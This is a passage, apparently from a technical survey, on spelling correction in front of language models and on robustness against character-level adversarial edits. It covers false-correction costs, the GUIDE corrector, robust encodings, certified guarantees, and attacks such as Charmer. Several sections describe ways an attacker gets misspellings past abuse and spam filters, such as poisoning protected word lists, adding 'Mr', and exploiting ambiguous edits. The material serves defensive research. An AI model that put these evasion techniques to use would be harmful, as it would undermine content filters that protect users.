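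The condition treats all words as equally important. Let k be the harm of one false correction divided by the benefit of one repair. Correction then pays only if

t × r > k × u × f

With k = 10 and the other values unchanged, more than a quarter of all words would have to be misspelled. A k of 10 or more is quite plausible for drug names. Changing a correct name to that of another drug could lead to the wrong treatment, whereas repairing "teh" brings almost no benefit because a current language model can usually read it without help.

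Drug names can also be misspelt, so a corrector shouldn't necessarily ignore them. According to *Combining string and phonetic similarity matching to identify misspelt names of drugs*, up to one in six entries of generic names in drug information systems contains a spelling error. Changing a correct drug name and leaving a misspelt one can both cause harm, so it makes sense to calculate the condition separately for drug names, personal names and ordinary words, and set a different rule for each. An operator might correct ordinary words automatically but ask a person to confirm any change to a drug name.

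The operator can estimate u and f by running the corrector on the sample of real text used to compare word lists and counting the legitimate words it changes. If the users belong to several language communities, each community needs its own count, because a corrector with an average f of 10% could change half of the unlisted names in one small group.

### GUIDE, a corrector for search queries

Search queries are short, so the surrounding words often can't show whether a rare word is an error. In *GUIDE*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a corrector for queries that Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, will later suggest to users. They argue that false corrections often do more harm than missed errors in this setting, though they don't measure the two kinds of harm.

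Chinese users often misspell a word deliberately. The query 钱途, literally "money road", is a pun on 前途, "future prospects", which sounds the same. Free rewriting by a language model tends to replace such queries with more common phrases, so GUIDE restricts the replacements it can make:

1. It replaces each character in the query with a code. All characters with the same pronunciation, ignoring tone, share one code.
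2. A network that has learned from past queries reconstructs a query from the codes, giving more weight to frequent and recent ones.
3. A second network does the same with codes for characters that look alike.
4. If the two networks propose different queries, GUIDE keeps the one whose probability is closer to that of the original query.

The result always has as many characters as the original, and each changed character sounds or looks like the one the user typed.

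Correction can still alter rare names. GUIDE changed 播音苏杨, apparently a reference to a broadcaster called Su Yang, to 播音素养 ("broadcasting skills"). The last two characters of both queries are pronounced "suyang", so they have the same codes. The first network therefore couldn't distinguish the queries, and it favoured the more common phrase.

On 30,000 Kuaishou queries, about half of them misspelled, GUIDE had a precision of 67% and a recall of 85%. The best competing method, which used a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters, had a precision of 17% and a recall of 65%. GUIDE had an advantage in this test because it had learned from 180 million Kuaishou queries. On a public set of queries, the Qwen3 method corrected more errors than GUIDE (70% against 53%) and was only slightly less precise (36% against 42%).

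Even GUIDE's precision implies many false corrections. If Yang and colleagues used the usual definitions, GUIDE repaired about 12,700 of the 15,000 misspelled Kuaishou queries and made about 6,200 wrong changes. At most 2,300 of these were failed repairs of misspelled queries, so it altered at least 3,900 correct queries, or 26% of them. At that rate, more than about 23% of queries would have to be misspelled for GUIDE to repair more than it damages.

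The false-correction rate may be much lower in live use, since the test set probably contained unusually many difficult queries. In a ten-day trial on the platform, the share of misspelled queries was 0.40% with GUIDE and 2.01% with the previous corrector, a Qwen model trained on human corrections. However, this measure doesn't count cases where a valid query is changed into a different valid query, such as Su Yang into "skills".

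### Protected words and instructions to a language model

The simplest safeguard is a list of words that the corrector must never change. A company can fill it with its product names, staff names and place names, and an automatic count of unknown words can suggest more. In the nursing-home records, Lu and colleagues found no misspelled drug names among about 2,100 frequent entries, though a few had non-standard spellings. An unknown word that many different people use is therefore probably legitimate. The list needs regular updating, and each new entry can hide a real-word error, as with any longer word list.

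A protected list also gives an attacker spellings that the corrector will leave unchanged. If a shop protects the clothing brand "FCUK", an abusive user can write it in place of the obscenity. If the system adds frequent words automatically, an attacker with many accounts can get a misspelling onto the list by repeating it.

Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues combined several protected lists with written rules for a language model in *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (2026). In their study, volunteers saw a German word and typed the first three words that came to mind. The answers included film titles, brands and the names of public figures, so a dictionary alone would have rejected many valid ones. The team checked them in stages:

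1. The spellchecker Hunspell accepted 84.5% of the answers.
2. Trying other capitals and other spellings of "ä", "ö", "ü" and "ß" raised this to 94.4%.
3. Searching for German Wikipedia articles with the same or a related title raised it to 97.2%.
4. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b corrected the remaining 27,959 answers, which brought the share of accepted answers to 98.8%.

The model was instructed to change as little as possible. It had to keep any answer that was correct German, a correctly spelled proper name, or correct in another language, unless the foreign word was a typical misspelling of a German one. The instructions gave "Homo sapiens" and "The Big Bang Theory" as examples of answers to keep. The model also received the cue word and the volunteer's other two answers, which could help it recognise a film title or a brand.

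On 500 difficult answers, gpt-oss-120b agreed with human correctors 66% of the time, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout agreed 45% of the time. Aeschbach and colleagues don't report how often the disagreements came from a model changing a valid word, or how the models would have performed without the rule. The study therefore provides an example of how to write such instructions, but doesn't measure how well they protect rare words. The earlier stages probably protected more words, because the model received only the answers they had not accepted. An operator can do the same by sending a language model only the words that every list rejects.

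Two of the rules are unsuitable for an ordinary corrector. One was to complete fragments, such as turning "keit" into "Notwendigkeit" when the cue was "notwendig". The other was to keep only the first word when an answer contained several.

Attackers can exploit the exemption for foreign words, because many misspellings are words in some language. "Kil", for example, is a misspelling of "kill" but also Dutch for "chilly". The Wikipedia stage has a similar weakness, since it accepts anything that has an article. It can also wrongly correct a rare name, because the search may lead to an article about something with a similar name.

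### Detecting names

A named-entity recognition program can find names that no list contains, so the corrector can skip them. But this adds a second model to run before every request, and that model makes more mistakes on some groups' names than on others. *Behind the Mask* (2022) compared systems that find personal names in order to hide them, and reports that they missed Asian and Pacific Islander names especially often. The gap also appeared in a set of names balanced by how common they are in the United States, so rarity didn't explain it.

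The systems missed short names more often than names of six or seven letters. Among names of the same length, they usually missed Asian and Pacific Islander names more often than Hispanic or white names. Short names also tend to have the most listed words within one or two edits, so the detector is least reliable for many of the names that most need protection.

*Behind the Mask* also reports that the systems missed 42% of given names that might be ordinary words and 24% of other given names. Missing the first kind matters less for correction, because names such as "Joy" and "Blessing" are already in any English word list, so the corrector leaves them unchanged even when the detector misses them.

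An attacker can try to make a misspelled word look like a name, for instance by putting "Mr" in front of it. If the detector accepts the word as a name, the misspelling reaches the language model unchanged.

### Stricter rules for short and capitalised words

Dyal-Chand suggests that autocorrect should leave capitalised words alone. This takes little compute and needs no list of names, but it doesn't help people who type their names in lower case. It also exempts the first word of every sentence, and in German it would exempt every noun. That would have kept the feminine ending of "Moderatorin", but also left every misspelled noun uncorrected. In English, the operator can limit the rule to capitals in the middle of a sentence. An attacker can still avoid correction by capitalising a misspelled word, and a classifier that ignores capitals will treat it the same as the lower-case version.

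An operator can also exempt short words from correction, since so many other words are spelled similarly. *Matching health information seekers' queries to medical terms* reports that the spelling service of RxNorm, a US database of drug names, suggests names only for unknown words of at least five letters. A general corrector with the same limit would leave "Shri" and "bae" unchanged, but it would also miss typos such as "teh" and "frm". An attacker could then write "nto" for "not" and reverse the meaning of a sentence. A milder rule allows one edit in short words and two in long ones.

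### Requiring a clear winner

A corrector can also leave a word unchanged when the two best candidates have similar scores. For "acress", the noisy-channel scores of "across" and "actress" were 2.8 and 2.7, so a corrector that required the best score to be at least three times the second would have made no change. For "frm" in "Please sign the frm", context made "form" about a hundred times as likely as "firm", so the same rule would allow the correction.

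The rule leaves ambiguous errors uncorrected. It also does not protect a rare word that has only one close neighbour. If "Osian" is missing from the list and "Asian" is the only listed word within one edit, the rule changes "Osian" to "Asian". To protect "Osian", the corrector must replace a word only when the candidate scores higher than the word as typed by some margin, as Jurafsky and Martin describe. This requires an estimate of how likely an unfamiliar name is at that point in the sentence.

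An attacker can look for misspellings that are equally close to two words. "Hste" is one edit from both "hate" and "haste". If the corrector gives them similar scores, it leaves "hste" as it is, and an abuse filter may not recognise it.

### Showing the model both versions, or asking the user

When the corrector has low confidence in a change, it can pass on both the original and corrected text. If it changed "Osian" to "Asian", for example, the language model receives both words and can use the rest of the conversation to choose between them. This makes the input up to twice as long, though marking only the changed words adds much less text. The method suits models that follow written instructions, but a small classifier would need new training to use both versions.

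Passing the original text to the model along with the corrected text gives up part of the protection against attacks. Every misspelling again produces a distinct input, so sensitivity rises to that of a system without a corrector. This arrangement therefore suits a help desk better than a spam filter.

Asking the user is the surest way to find out what an honest writer meant. A search engine can show results for the corrected query with a link to the original, and a medical assistant can ask which of two drugs the user means. But each question takes time, and a system that processes stored documents has nobody to ask. The burden also falls mainly on people whose names are missing from the list, who may have to confirm them repeatedly. The system could avoid these repeated questions by saving each confirmed spelling for that user's later messages.

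Asking the sender whether a misspelling was intended doesn't help a filter, because a spammer will say that it was. For the same reason, spellings that users confirm should not be added to the word list of any filter that checks their messages.

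## Giving easily confused words the same code to obtain a guarantee

The correctors described so far have to guess which word the writer meant, so an attacker can look for misspellings that make them guess wrong. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) avoids guessing by putting easily confused words into groups, replacing each word with its group's code, and training the classifier on the codes. If every permitted misspelling of a word has the same code as the word itself, the classifier receives the same input for all of them.

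### Five words that share misspellings

Suppose an attacker can make one edit in each word but can't change its first or last letter. Jones and colleagues use the words "at", "aunt", "abet", "about" and "abrupt" as an example. "Aut" could be "at" with an added letter or "aunt" with a missing one. If "at" and "aunt" have different codes, an attacker can change the code of at least one of them by misspelling it as "aut". Both words are guaranteed to keep their code only if they share the same one.

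Other pairs have the same problem:

| Misspelling | Possible originals |
|---|---|
| aut | at, aunt |
| aet | at, abet |
| abnt | aunt, abet |
| abot | abet, about |
| abrut | about, abrupt |

"At" and "about" have no misspelling in common, but each shares one with "abet". Guaranteeing the outcome for all five words requires giving them the same code, so the classifier can't distinguish "at" from "about".

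Shared codes also deal with real-word errors. If "form" and "from" have the same code, typing one for the other makes no difference.

### Stability and fidelity

Jones and colleagues judge a grouping by its stability and fidelity. Stability is high when misspelling a word rarely changes its code, and fidelity is high when the codes preserve enough differences between words for a classifier to stay accurate on clean text.

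Let B(w) be the set of permitted forms of a word w, including w itself, and let π(v) be the code of a form v. The codes an attacker can produce from w are

B_π(w) = { π(v) : v in B(w) }

The stability of a grouping C is then

Stab(C) = − Σ ρ(w) |B_π(w)|

Here ρ(w) is the word's share of running text, and |B_π(w)| is the number of codes in the set. The best value is −1, reached when every word has only one code. Like sensitivity, this measures how many distinct inputs an attacker can create.

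Fidelity is harder to define because different tasks need different distinctions. Jones and colleagues illustrate this with numbers. The numbers 2 and 6 can share a code if the task is to find the remainder after division by 2, but not if it is division by 3. Since they wanted one set of codes for many tasks, they penalised all merging of words:

Fid(C) = − Σ ρ(w) ‖v_w − μ_c(w)‖²

The vector v_w has a 1 in the position for word w and 0 everywhere else. The vector μ_c(w) is the average of these vectors over the word's group, weighted by frequency. For a group of two words with frequencies a and b, the penalty is 2ab/(a + b). If b is much smaller than a, this is about 2b, so grouping a rare word with a common one adds little penalty, much less than grouping two common words. When a rare word shares a code with a common one, the classifier learns to treat the code as the common word and makes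 most of its mistakes on the rare one.

Giving every word the same code maximises stability but makes the text useless. Giving every word its own code maximises fidelity but lets an attacker change the codes. Jones and colleagues combine the two measures with a weight γ between 0 and 1:

Φ(C) = γ Fid(C) + (1 − γ) Stab(C)

The aim is to maximise Φ, because both of its terms are negative penalties, although the paper sometimes refers to minimising it. The table applies the formulas to the five words, with invented frequencies of 60% for "at", 35% for "about", 3% for "aunt", 1.5% for "abrupt" and 0.5% for "abet".

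| Grouping | Stability | Fidelity | Φ with γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five together | −1.000 | −0.516 | −0.855 |
| "at", "aunt", "abet" / "about", "abrupt" | −1.005 | −0.095 | −0.732 |
| All separate | −1.060 | 0 | −0.742 |

The middle grouping scores best. It separates the two common words, and only "abet", the rarest, has misspellings with another group's code.

### Building the groups

Connected-component clustering is the simpler of the two methods that Jones and colleagues tested. It links any two words that share a misspelling, then gives the same code to all words joined by a chain of links. This maximises stability and corresponds to γ = 0.

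Such chains can produce damaging groups. "Hate", "have" and "he" can all become "hae", so they share a code, and an abuse filter could recognise "hate" only from the words around it.

Agglomerative clustering starts with each word in its own group. It repeatedly merges the two linked groups whose union raises Φ most, and stops when no merger would raise it. With the frequencies above, it first joins "at" and "aunt", then "about" and "abrupt", and then adds "abet" to the first group. It stops there because merging the two remaining groups would lower Φ.

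The reference vocabulary contained the 100,000 words with GloVe embeddings that were most frequent in a large collection of American English. Jones and colleagues set γ to 0.3, which gave the highest robust accuracy on a development set of film reviews. They built the groups once and used them for every task, but trained a separate BERT classifier on encoded text for each task.

Each group's code is its most frequent word, so BERT can still use what it learned from ordinary text. With connected components, "form", "firm", "farm" and "forum" all become "from". BERT receives "Please sign the from" whether the writer typed "form" or "frm". But BERT is trained with "from" in place of "form", so it can learn to interpret the word from context.

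An unlisted word gets the code of the most frequent listed word it could be a misspelling of. If there is no such word, BERT receives the marker it uses for a hidden word. The method therefore also replaces rare words that are spelled correctly. If "Seren" isn't on the list, the name gets the code of a word such as "seen" or "seven", and an unlisted drug name with no close neighbour becomes the hidden-word marker.

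### Checking every permitted misspelling

The sentence "The movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 permitted variants, counting the original. "The" has 78 forms: itself, 51 with a letter added, 25 with the "h" replaced, and "te", with the "h" deleted. "Movie" has 182 forms, "was" has 78 and "miserable" has 390, and the total is the product of the four numbers. Film reviews in the SST-2 collection average about 10⁹⁷ variants, so running BERT on all of them is impossible.

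The codes make this unnecessary because each word's code depends only on that word. For the example sentence, a program looks up 78 + 182 + 78 + 390 = 728 word forms and lists the codes that each position can take. The number of different encoded sentences is the product of the number of codes at each position:

|B_α(x)| = |B_π(x₁)| × |B_π(x₂)| × … × |B_π(x_L)|

If three of the words have one possible code each and the fourth has two, BERT has to classify only two sentences. If it classifies both correctly, it is correct on all 431,842,320 variants. Repeating this check for every test example gives the exact robust accuracy rather than an upper bound.

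With agglomerative codes, an average of 46% of test examples had only one possible encoding. The share ranged from 25% on the hardest task to 66% on film reviews. On those two tasks, most examples had fewer than nine possible encodings. Across all tasks, 0.009% of examples had more than 10,000, and Jones and colleagues counted these as successful attacks without checking them.

This shortcut doesn't work for a corrector that uses context, because changing one word can affect how another is corrected, so there are still far too many combinations to check.

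An operator could also run the check on incoming messages. If a permitted edit turns one lower-case word into another, a permitted edit can also turn it back, so the possible originals are among the variants of the received text. If the classifier gives all of these variants the same label, the edits didn't affect the label. The label could still be wrong, since the classifier may also misjudge the original.

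### Results on six tasks

Jones and colleagues compared agglomerative codes with the network of Pruthi and colleagues, using neutral backoff. Both fed a BERT classifier. The table gives accuracy in per cent on six tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests.

| Task | BERT, clean | Corrector, clean | Codes, clean | Corrector, attacked | Codes, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
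| Film reviews (SST-2) | 93.8 | 89.6 | 83.1 | 53.2 | 80.7 |
| Paraphrases in news (MRPC) | 87.7 | 80.9 | 83.8 | 30.1 | 80.9 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 91.3 | 87.6 | 85.0 | 52.0 | 81.4 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 84.6 | 75.9 | 69.1 | 23.0 | 62.8 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 88.6 | 80.5 | 76.6 | 32.3 | 71.9 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 71.1 | 54.9 | 59.2 | 21.3 | 49.8 |
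| Average | 86.2 | 78.2 | 76.1 | 35.3 | 71.3 |

The corrector's 35.3% comes from a heuristic attack that altered one word at a time, kept the five most promising versions and tried only a few edits per word. A full search could only lower that figure. The codes' 71.3% accounts for every permitted edit. Under the same heuristic attack, the codes scored 73.4% and BERT without a defence scored 6.6%.

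Connected components had an average clean accuracy of 72.7% and a robust accuracy of 70.0%. Separating some common words therefore improved both figures, even though it gave attackers more codes to choose from. As γ rose further, clean accuracy on film reviews kept improving, but robust accuracy eventually fell.

The codes lowered average clean accuracy by ten points, a large loss for a system that is rarely attacked. If a share q of inputs is under the worst permitted attack, average accuracy is 76.1 − 4.8q with the codes and at most 86.2 − 79.6q for undefended BERT, so the codes are certain to do better once q exceeds about 13.5%. The threshold against the corrector, which itself lost eight points on clean text, is 5.5%. A corrector that left unknown words unchanged might well lose less accuracy on clean text, which would raise that threshold.

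The loss also varied greatly between tasks, from 4 points on news paraphrases to more than 15 on MNLI. Paraphrase tasks may suffer less because a word that appears in both sentences gets the same code in each. On RTE, which has two possible answers, robust accuracy was 49.8%. If both answers were equally common, a program that always gave the same one would score about as well and would never be affected by typos, so a guarantee of robustness is of little use when the classifier is this inaccurate.

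In all six tasks, the model chooses a label. A chatbot or translation system has to determine whether the writer meant "form" or "firm". An operator who can't retrain the model also can't teach it to interpret the codes.

### Which edits the guarantee covers

The attacker may alter every word in the text, but may make only one edit per word: adding a lower-case letter, deleting a character, replacing a character with any letter, or swapping two neighbouring characters. The first and last characters must stay the same. "Thae mvie wis misreable" is permitted, but "th movie as miserable" isn't. The guarantee doesn't cover a second edit in the same word, added or missing spaces, inserted symbols, or the replacement of a word with a synonym. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that attacks outside the permitted edits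 can easily defeat the codes.

On each task, an attack that altered only four words could lower accuracy as much as one that altered every word, so allowing the attacker more than four changes doesn't make the defence's task much harder.

The loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on which edits the codes must cover. Jones and colleagues built another set of codes for attacks that rearrange a word's inner letters. Two words need the same code only if they have the same first letter, the same last letter and the same inner letters in any order, which Sperduti and Moreo found to be rare. Average clean accuracy was 81.4%, about five points below ordinary BERT. Robust accuracy was also 81.4%, because rearranging the inner letters cannot change a word's code. These codes give no guarantee against a missing or mistyped letter.

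### Related codes and later guarantees

Other kinds of code tolerate changes to words without giving an exact guarantee. *On-Device Text Representations Robust To Misspellings via Projections* (2019) describes codes computed from the short letter sequences in a text. A misspelling affects only a few of the sequences, so the code usually changes little. But even a small change gives the classifier a different input, so the effect has to be measured by experiment.

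Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, give synonyms a shared code. They group words by the distance between their embeddings, which they first adjust with Mrkšić and colleagues' method for moving opposites apart. On long film reviews, BERT's clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 89.5%, but its accuracy under three synonym attacks rose from 24.5–40.7% to 89.3%. Giving synonyms the same code does less harm than giving words such as "hate" and "have" the same code, because replacing a word with its synonym usually preserves the meaning.

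Wang and colleagues also tested whether losing distinctions between words matters. When they replaced 10% of the words in news articles with arbitrary ones, a classifier's accuracy fell by only 2.4%. However, the classifier only had to identify each article's topic, which many different words can reveal. The larger losses on MNLI and RTE show that other tasks depend more on individual words.

Later work on guarantees against edits has mostly used other methods. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, randomly delete most of the words in a text, classify many of the shortened copies and take the most common label. An altered word is missing from most copies, so it can affect only a limited share of the votes. Let p be the probability of deleting each word, μ₁ a lower bound on the winning label's share of the votes, and μ₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's share. The label then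 stays the same under any r word edits, where

r = ⌊ log_p ( (2 + μ₂ − μ₁) / 2 ) ⌋

With p = 0.9, μ₁ = 0.98 and μ₂ = 0.02, r is 6. An edit here means adding, deleting or replacing a whole word, so a badly misspelled word counts as one edit, even if its first letter is wrong. A space inserted into a word counts as two.

For spam detection, the method lowered RoBERTa's clean accuracy from 98.0% to 97.8%, and the median guarantee covered six edits in messages that averaged 228 words. On long film reviews, clean accuracy fell by five points and the median guarantee covered only two edits. Across the five datasets, the loss in clean accuracy ranged from 0.2 to 5.2 points, well below the average loss for Jones and colleagues' codes, though the tasks differed.

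This guarantee doesn't protect against an attacker who misspells every word. It is also calculated from random samples, so it holds only with 95% probability. Huang and colleagues ran the classifier on 1,000 shortened copies to choose a label and on another 4,000 to calculate the guarantee, which would take a lot of computation with a large language model. *AdaptDel* (2025) extends the method by varying the deletion rate with the length of the text, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses the same kind of guarantee to look for ones that require less computation.

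Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, give a deterministic guarantee that needs only one run of the classifier. They calculate an upper bound, G, on how much one character edit can change the gap between two labels' scores. If the winning label leads by m, changing the result takes at least m/G edits. The guarantee covers edits anywhere in the text, including to first letters and spaces.

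This method has low accuracy. On news topics, its best classifier scored 74.8% on clean text, and its guaranteed accuracy was 38.8% under one edit in the whole text and 13.9% under two. On the short film reviews that Jones and colleagues used, the best guaranteed accuracy under one edit was 18.7%. The method works only for convolutional networks, an older and simpler design than BERT, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues name tokenisers as one obstacle to extending it. *CluCERT* (2025) offers guarantees for large language models, but against synonym replacement rather than misspelling.

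## Testing the defence against an attacker who knows it

Random typing errors are a weak test of a corrector because an attacker doesn't choose edits at random. Suppose a film review has 30,000 versions that differ from it by one character, and 10 of them make the system fail. A random edit has a 1 in 3,000 chance of causing a failure, but an attacker who can try every version will always find one.

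An attacker who knows about the defence looks for edits that still mislead the model after correction. A fair test therefore uses edits selected by their effect on the final output of the corrector and model together. The 2018 tests of ready-made spellcheckers instead used edits selected to fool the classifier without a spellchecker.

In *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) altered texts to fool one classifier, then gave them to a second classifier trained for the same task. Only 20% to 55% of the texts also fooled the second, depending on the dataset and the classifiers. Adding a corrector also changes the system, so many edits chosen without it will fail even if other edits would succeed. These results suggest that a test using only edits chosen without the corrector can miss many successful attacks.

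### How the choice of attack affects the result

In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe a search called Charmer. It estimates which positions in a text most affect the classifier's output, tries different characters at the top 20, and keeps the most damaging version. It repeats this until the label changes or it reaches a set number of edits. With an alphabet of about 70 characters, Charmer tests roughly 1,600 versions of an average film review for each edit, about a tenth of the possible single-edit versions.

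The table compares Charmer with older attacks on two models that classify film reviews and have no corrector. For Llama 2, a chat model from 2023 with seven billion parameters, the team used a faster version of Charmer that tests fewer positions.

| Attack | Success against BERT | Average edits | Success against Llama 2 | Average edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 68.5% | 6.0 | 41.9% | 9.0 |
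| DeepWordBug | 81.4% | 3.7 | 50.8% | 5.2 |
| Pruthi and colleagues' search | 90.9% | 2.2 | – | – |
| Charmer | 100% | 1.5 | 95.5% | 2.6 |

Llama 2 looks about half as vulnerable when the test uses DeepWordBug instead of Charmer. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect a weak attack rather than a good defence. Newer models may resist Charmer better than Llama 2 did.

Charmer also needs the classifier's scores for each label, which an outsider may not see. A spam filter, for example, might reveal only whether a message got through. An attacker without the scores could build a similar system and choose edits that fool it, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that Charmer's edits worked considerably less often on models other than the one they were chosen for. A test that uses the scores shows what a well-informed attacker could do, and may overstate the risk from attackers who know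 less.

### Five limits on the attacker

Earlier tests of correctors restricted the attacker's edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list five limits:

- The attacker can't edit the same word twice.
- The first character of each word stays fixed.
- The last character stays fixed.
- Words of fewer than four characters stay unchanged.
- The attacker can use and alter only lowercase English letters.

They ran Charmer against two defended BERT classifiers for film reviews, allowing up to ten edits per review. One used the word recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues, which predicts each intended word from its letters and context. The other used the robust encodings of Jones and colleagues, which give easily confused words the same code. The table shows attack success rates with all five limits in place, with one lifted at a time, and with all five lifted.

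| Limits lifted | Word recogniser | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| Lowercase letters only | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| First character fixed | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Last character fixed | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| Short words unchanged | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| One edit per word | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

The classifier with robust encodings classified 83.9% of clean reviews correctly. Under attack with all five limits in place, it still classified about 83% correctly. When the team lifted only the letter restriction, accuracy fell to less than 2%.

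The word recogniser was much weaker even with all the limits. Its accuracy under attack was about 26%, compared with the 68% that Pruthi and colleagues reported for two edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed more edits and let the attacker replace a letter with any other letter rather than only a neighbouring key. Without the limits, Charmer needed an average of 1.28 edits to defeat the recogniser and 1.47 to defeat BERT without a corrector, so the recogniser gave no protection against this attacker.

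Each limit matches an assumption built into the defences. The letter restriction has the largest effect because both defences rely on spaces to show where words begin and end. Without the restriction, an attacker can change those boundaries, so the recogniser has to predict words from strings that aren't words, and the encodings assign codes to fragments. Removing unusual Unicode characters beforehand would probably not have helped much, because Charmer used only characters that occurred in the dataset.

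The limits on editing first and last characters matter because the recogniser relies on those letters, and the encodings' guarantee covers only edits between them.

An attacker who leaves short words unedited assumes that they have little effect on the classifier, though "not" can reverse the meaning of a review. Allowing edits to short words made no difference to the encodings, because Jones and colleagues had already covered edits to words such as "the" and "was".

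The encodings' guarantee holds only for words within one edit of the intended word. However, a second edit in the same word raised attack success only to 5.46%, so many words evidently kept a harmless code outside the guarantee.

### Which edits count as a fair attack

Defenders of the limits can reply that the limits keep each word readable. Without them, an attack may change what the text means to a person. If an attacker changes "not funny" to "now funny", a classifier that changes its label from negative to positive is correct, and counting this as a failure would exaggerate the system's weakness.

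Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that an attacker can spoil one word as long as the whole sentence keeps its meaning. They measured this by the cosine similarity between embeddings of the original and altered sentences. For attacks on the word recogniser, the similarity averaged 0.90 without the limits and 0.85 with them. The unrestricted attacks changed the text less because they needed fewer edits. But an embedding model is a poor substitute for human readers, because it can give similar embeddings to sentences with opposite meanings.

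The right limits depend on the system. A spammer doesn't mind an unreadable word if the recipient still understands the offer, so a test of a spam filter should lift all five limits. In a request to translate a prescription, a single changed word can matter, so a test should count only edits that leave every word recognisable.

Some tests in *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) use a different limit. The attacker can edit any part of a word, but no edit may create a new English word. This excludes changes such as "not" to "now" while still allowing errors in first letters. It also excludes real-word errors that a reader would recognise from context, such as "form" for "from", which makes the test easier for the defence in one respect.

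None of these results shows that a corrector fails on accidental errors. A help desk whose users have no reason to deceive it can still benefit from a corrector that an attacker would defeat every time. Typists make mistakes in first letters and spaces too, though, so tests for accidental errors should include them.

### Rejecting suspicious text

A system could refuse a suspicious message instead of correcting it. Dong and colleagues warn that refusal also blocks honest users when the detector raises a false alarm, and that an attacker could flood the system with suspicious messages to disrupt its service.

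They propose repairing the text instead. Their program runs two classifiers and treats a text as suspicious if the labels differ or the probabilities are far apart. It then makes many variants of the text, for example by replacing words with synonyms or translating it into another language and back. It collects the classifiers' labels for these variants until one label has enough support.

Dong and colleagues report that this repaired about 80% of altered texts. They tested it on texts from existing attack methods, which apparently did not account for the repair step, so the 80% may be too optimistic for the same reason as the early spellchecker results. The method also runs the classifiers many times, and even its fastest version took about a second per text.

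### Training the model on attacked text

Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider training on attacked text more promising than correction. During training, they ran Charmer to find a damaging single edit for each example. They trained BERT to label the original correctly and to make similar predictions for the edited text. They also trained another BERT model on attacks that replace whole words.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Success of one-character attacks | Success of word-replacement attacks |
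|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% |
| With character edits | 87.20% | 20.34% | 95.17% |
| With word replacements | 80.94% | 67.34% | 71.36% |

Training with character edits raised accuracy under a one-character attack from about 33% to 69%, but lowered accuracy on clean text by five points. It therefore improves overall accuracy if more than about 13% of inputs are attacked this way. This training did not protect against word replacement, and training with word replacements made models slightly more vulnerable to character edits.

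The 20.34% isn't directly comparable with the 100% for the two defences above, because the attacks on those defences could use up to ten edits. But if every attack on the word recogniser succeeded and the average was 1.28 edits, at most 28% needed two or more, so at least 72% needed only one. On film reviews, training on attacked text was therefore far better than the recogniser against an attacker who can make any single edit. The table doesn't show how the trained model would do against up to ten edits.

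An operator who can't retrain the whole system may be able to replace one part of it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues retrained the text half of CLIP, a model that gives images and captions embeddings in the same space. Image generators and search systems use CLIP's text encoder to read prompts. If f₀ is the original encoder and f the new one, training minimises

Σ max over S′ of |f₀(S) − f(S′)|²

Here S is a caption and S′ is any permitted alteration of it. The new encoder learns to give an altered caption nearly the same embedding as the original encoder gave the clean one, so the rest of the system can stay unchanged, as it can with a corrector.

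Accuracy at sorting news articles by topic under a one-character attack rose from 44.5% to 63.3%. In a related comparison, training on random edits added 9.9 points, while training on edits found by a search added 18.7. The search tried 50 positions and then 50 characters for each caption. It took about 3 seconds for a batch of 128 captions, while the full version of Charmer took 118 seconds, and the two methods produced almost equally robust encoders.

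Removing the ban on creating new English words during training lowered the system's accuracy at classifying clean images from 74.7% to 65.5%. This is probably because the encoder learned to treat different words, such as "cat" and "car", as the same, much as Jones and colleagues' encodings do.

### Guarantees under a limited edit distance

Testing with an attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, while a mathematical guarantee gives a lower bound. Abad Rocamora and colleagues calculated both in their 2025 work on Levenshtein distance. The table gives results for a small convolutional network that sorted news articles by topic and scored 74.8% on clean text.

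| Method | Accuracy, one edit | Accuracy, two edits | Time per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer (upper bound) | 62.2% | 46.5% | 7.3 s |
| Trying every version (exact) | 62.1% | too slow | 29 s |
| Guarantee (lower bound) | 38.8% | 13.9% | 0.01 s |

An exhaustive search showed that Charmer found nearly every failure a single edit could cause. The search was possible because the network was small and an article had at most 85,686 single-edit versions. With two edits, the true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 13.9% and 46.5%.

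The team calculates G, the limit on how much one character edit can change the score gap, by multiplying three kinds of factor:

G = (largest change to the character embeddings) × (largest magnification in each layer) × (weight of the final scores)

An ordinary network has a large G. In one comparison on film reviews, normally trained networks scored 86% to 89% on clean text, but their G was between 129 and 2,850, and the method couldn't guarantee any predictions. Dividing each layer's output by that layer's largest magnification keeps G at or below 1. With this change, the method could guarantee predictions for 7% to 11% of reviews, but clean accuracy fell to between 63% and 67%.

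Accuracy was easier to guarantee on longer texts, probably because one character matters less in them. In a test on only 50 long news articles, a fake-news detection network had a guaranteed accuracy of 91.3% under one edit and 75.3% under two.

Apart from the problem with tokenisers, the method is difficult to extend to transformers, the networks behind current language models, because a standard transformer has no fixed limit on how much it can magnify a change. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of this kind of guarantee, describes the same convolutional method in its section on language models.

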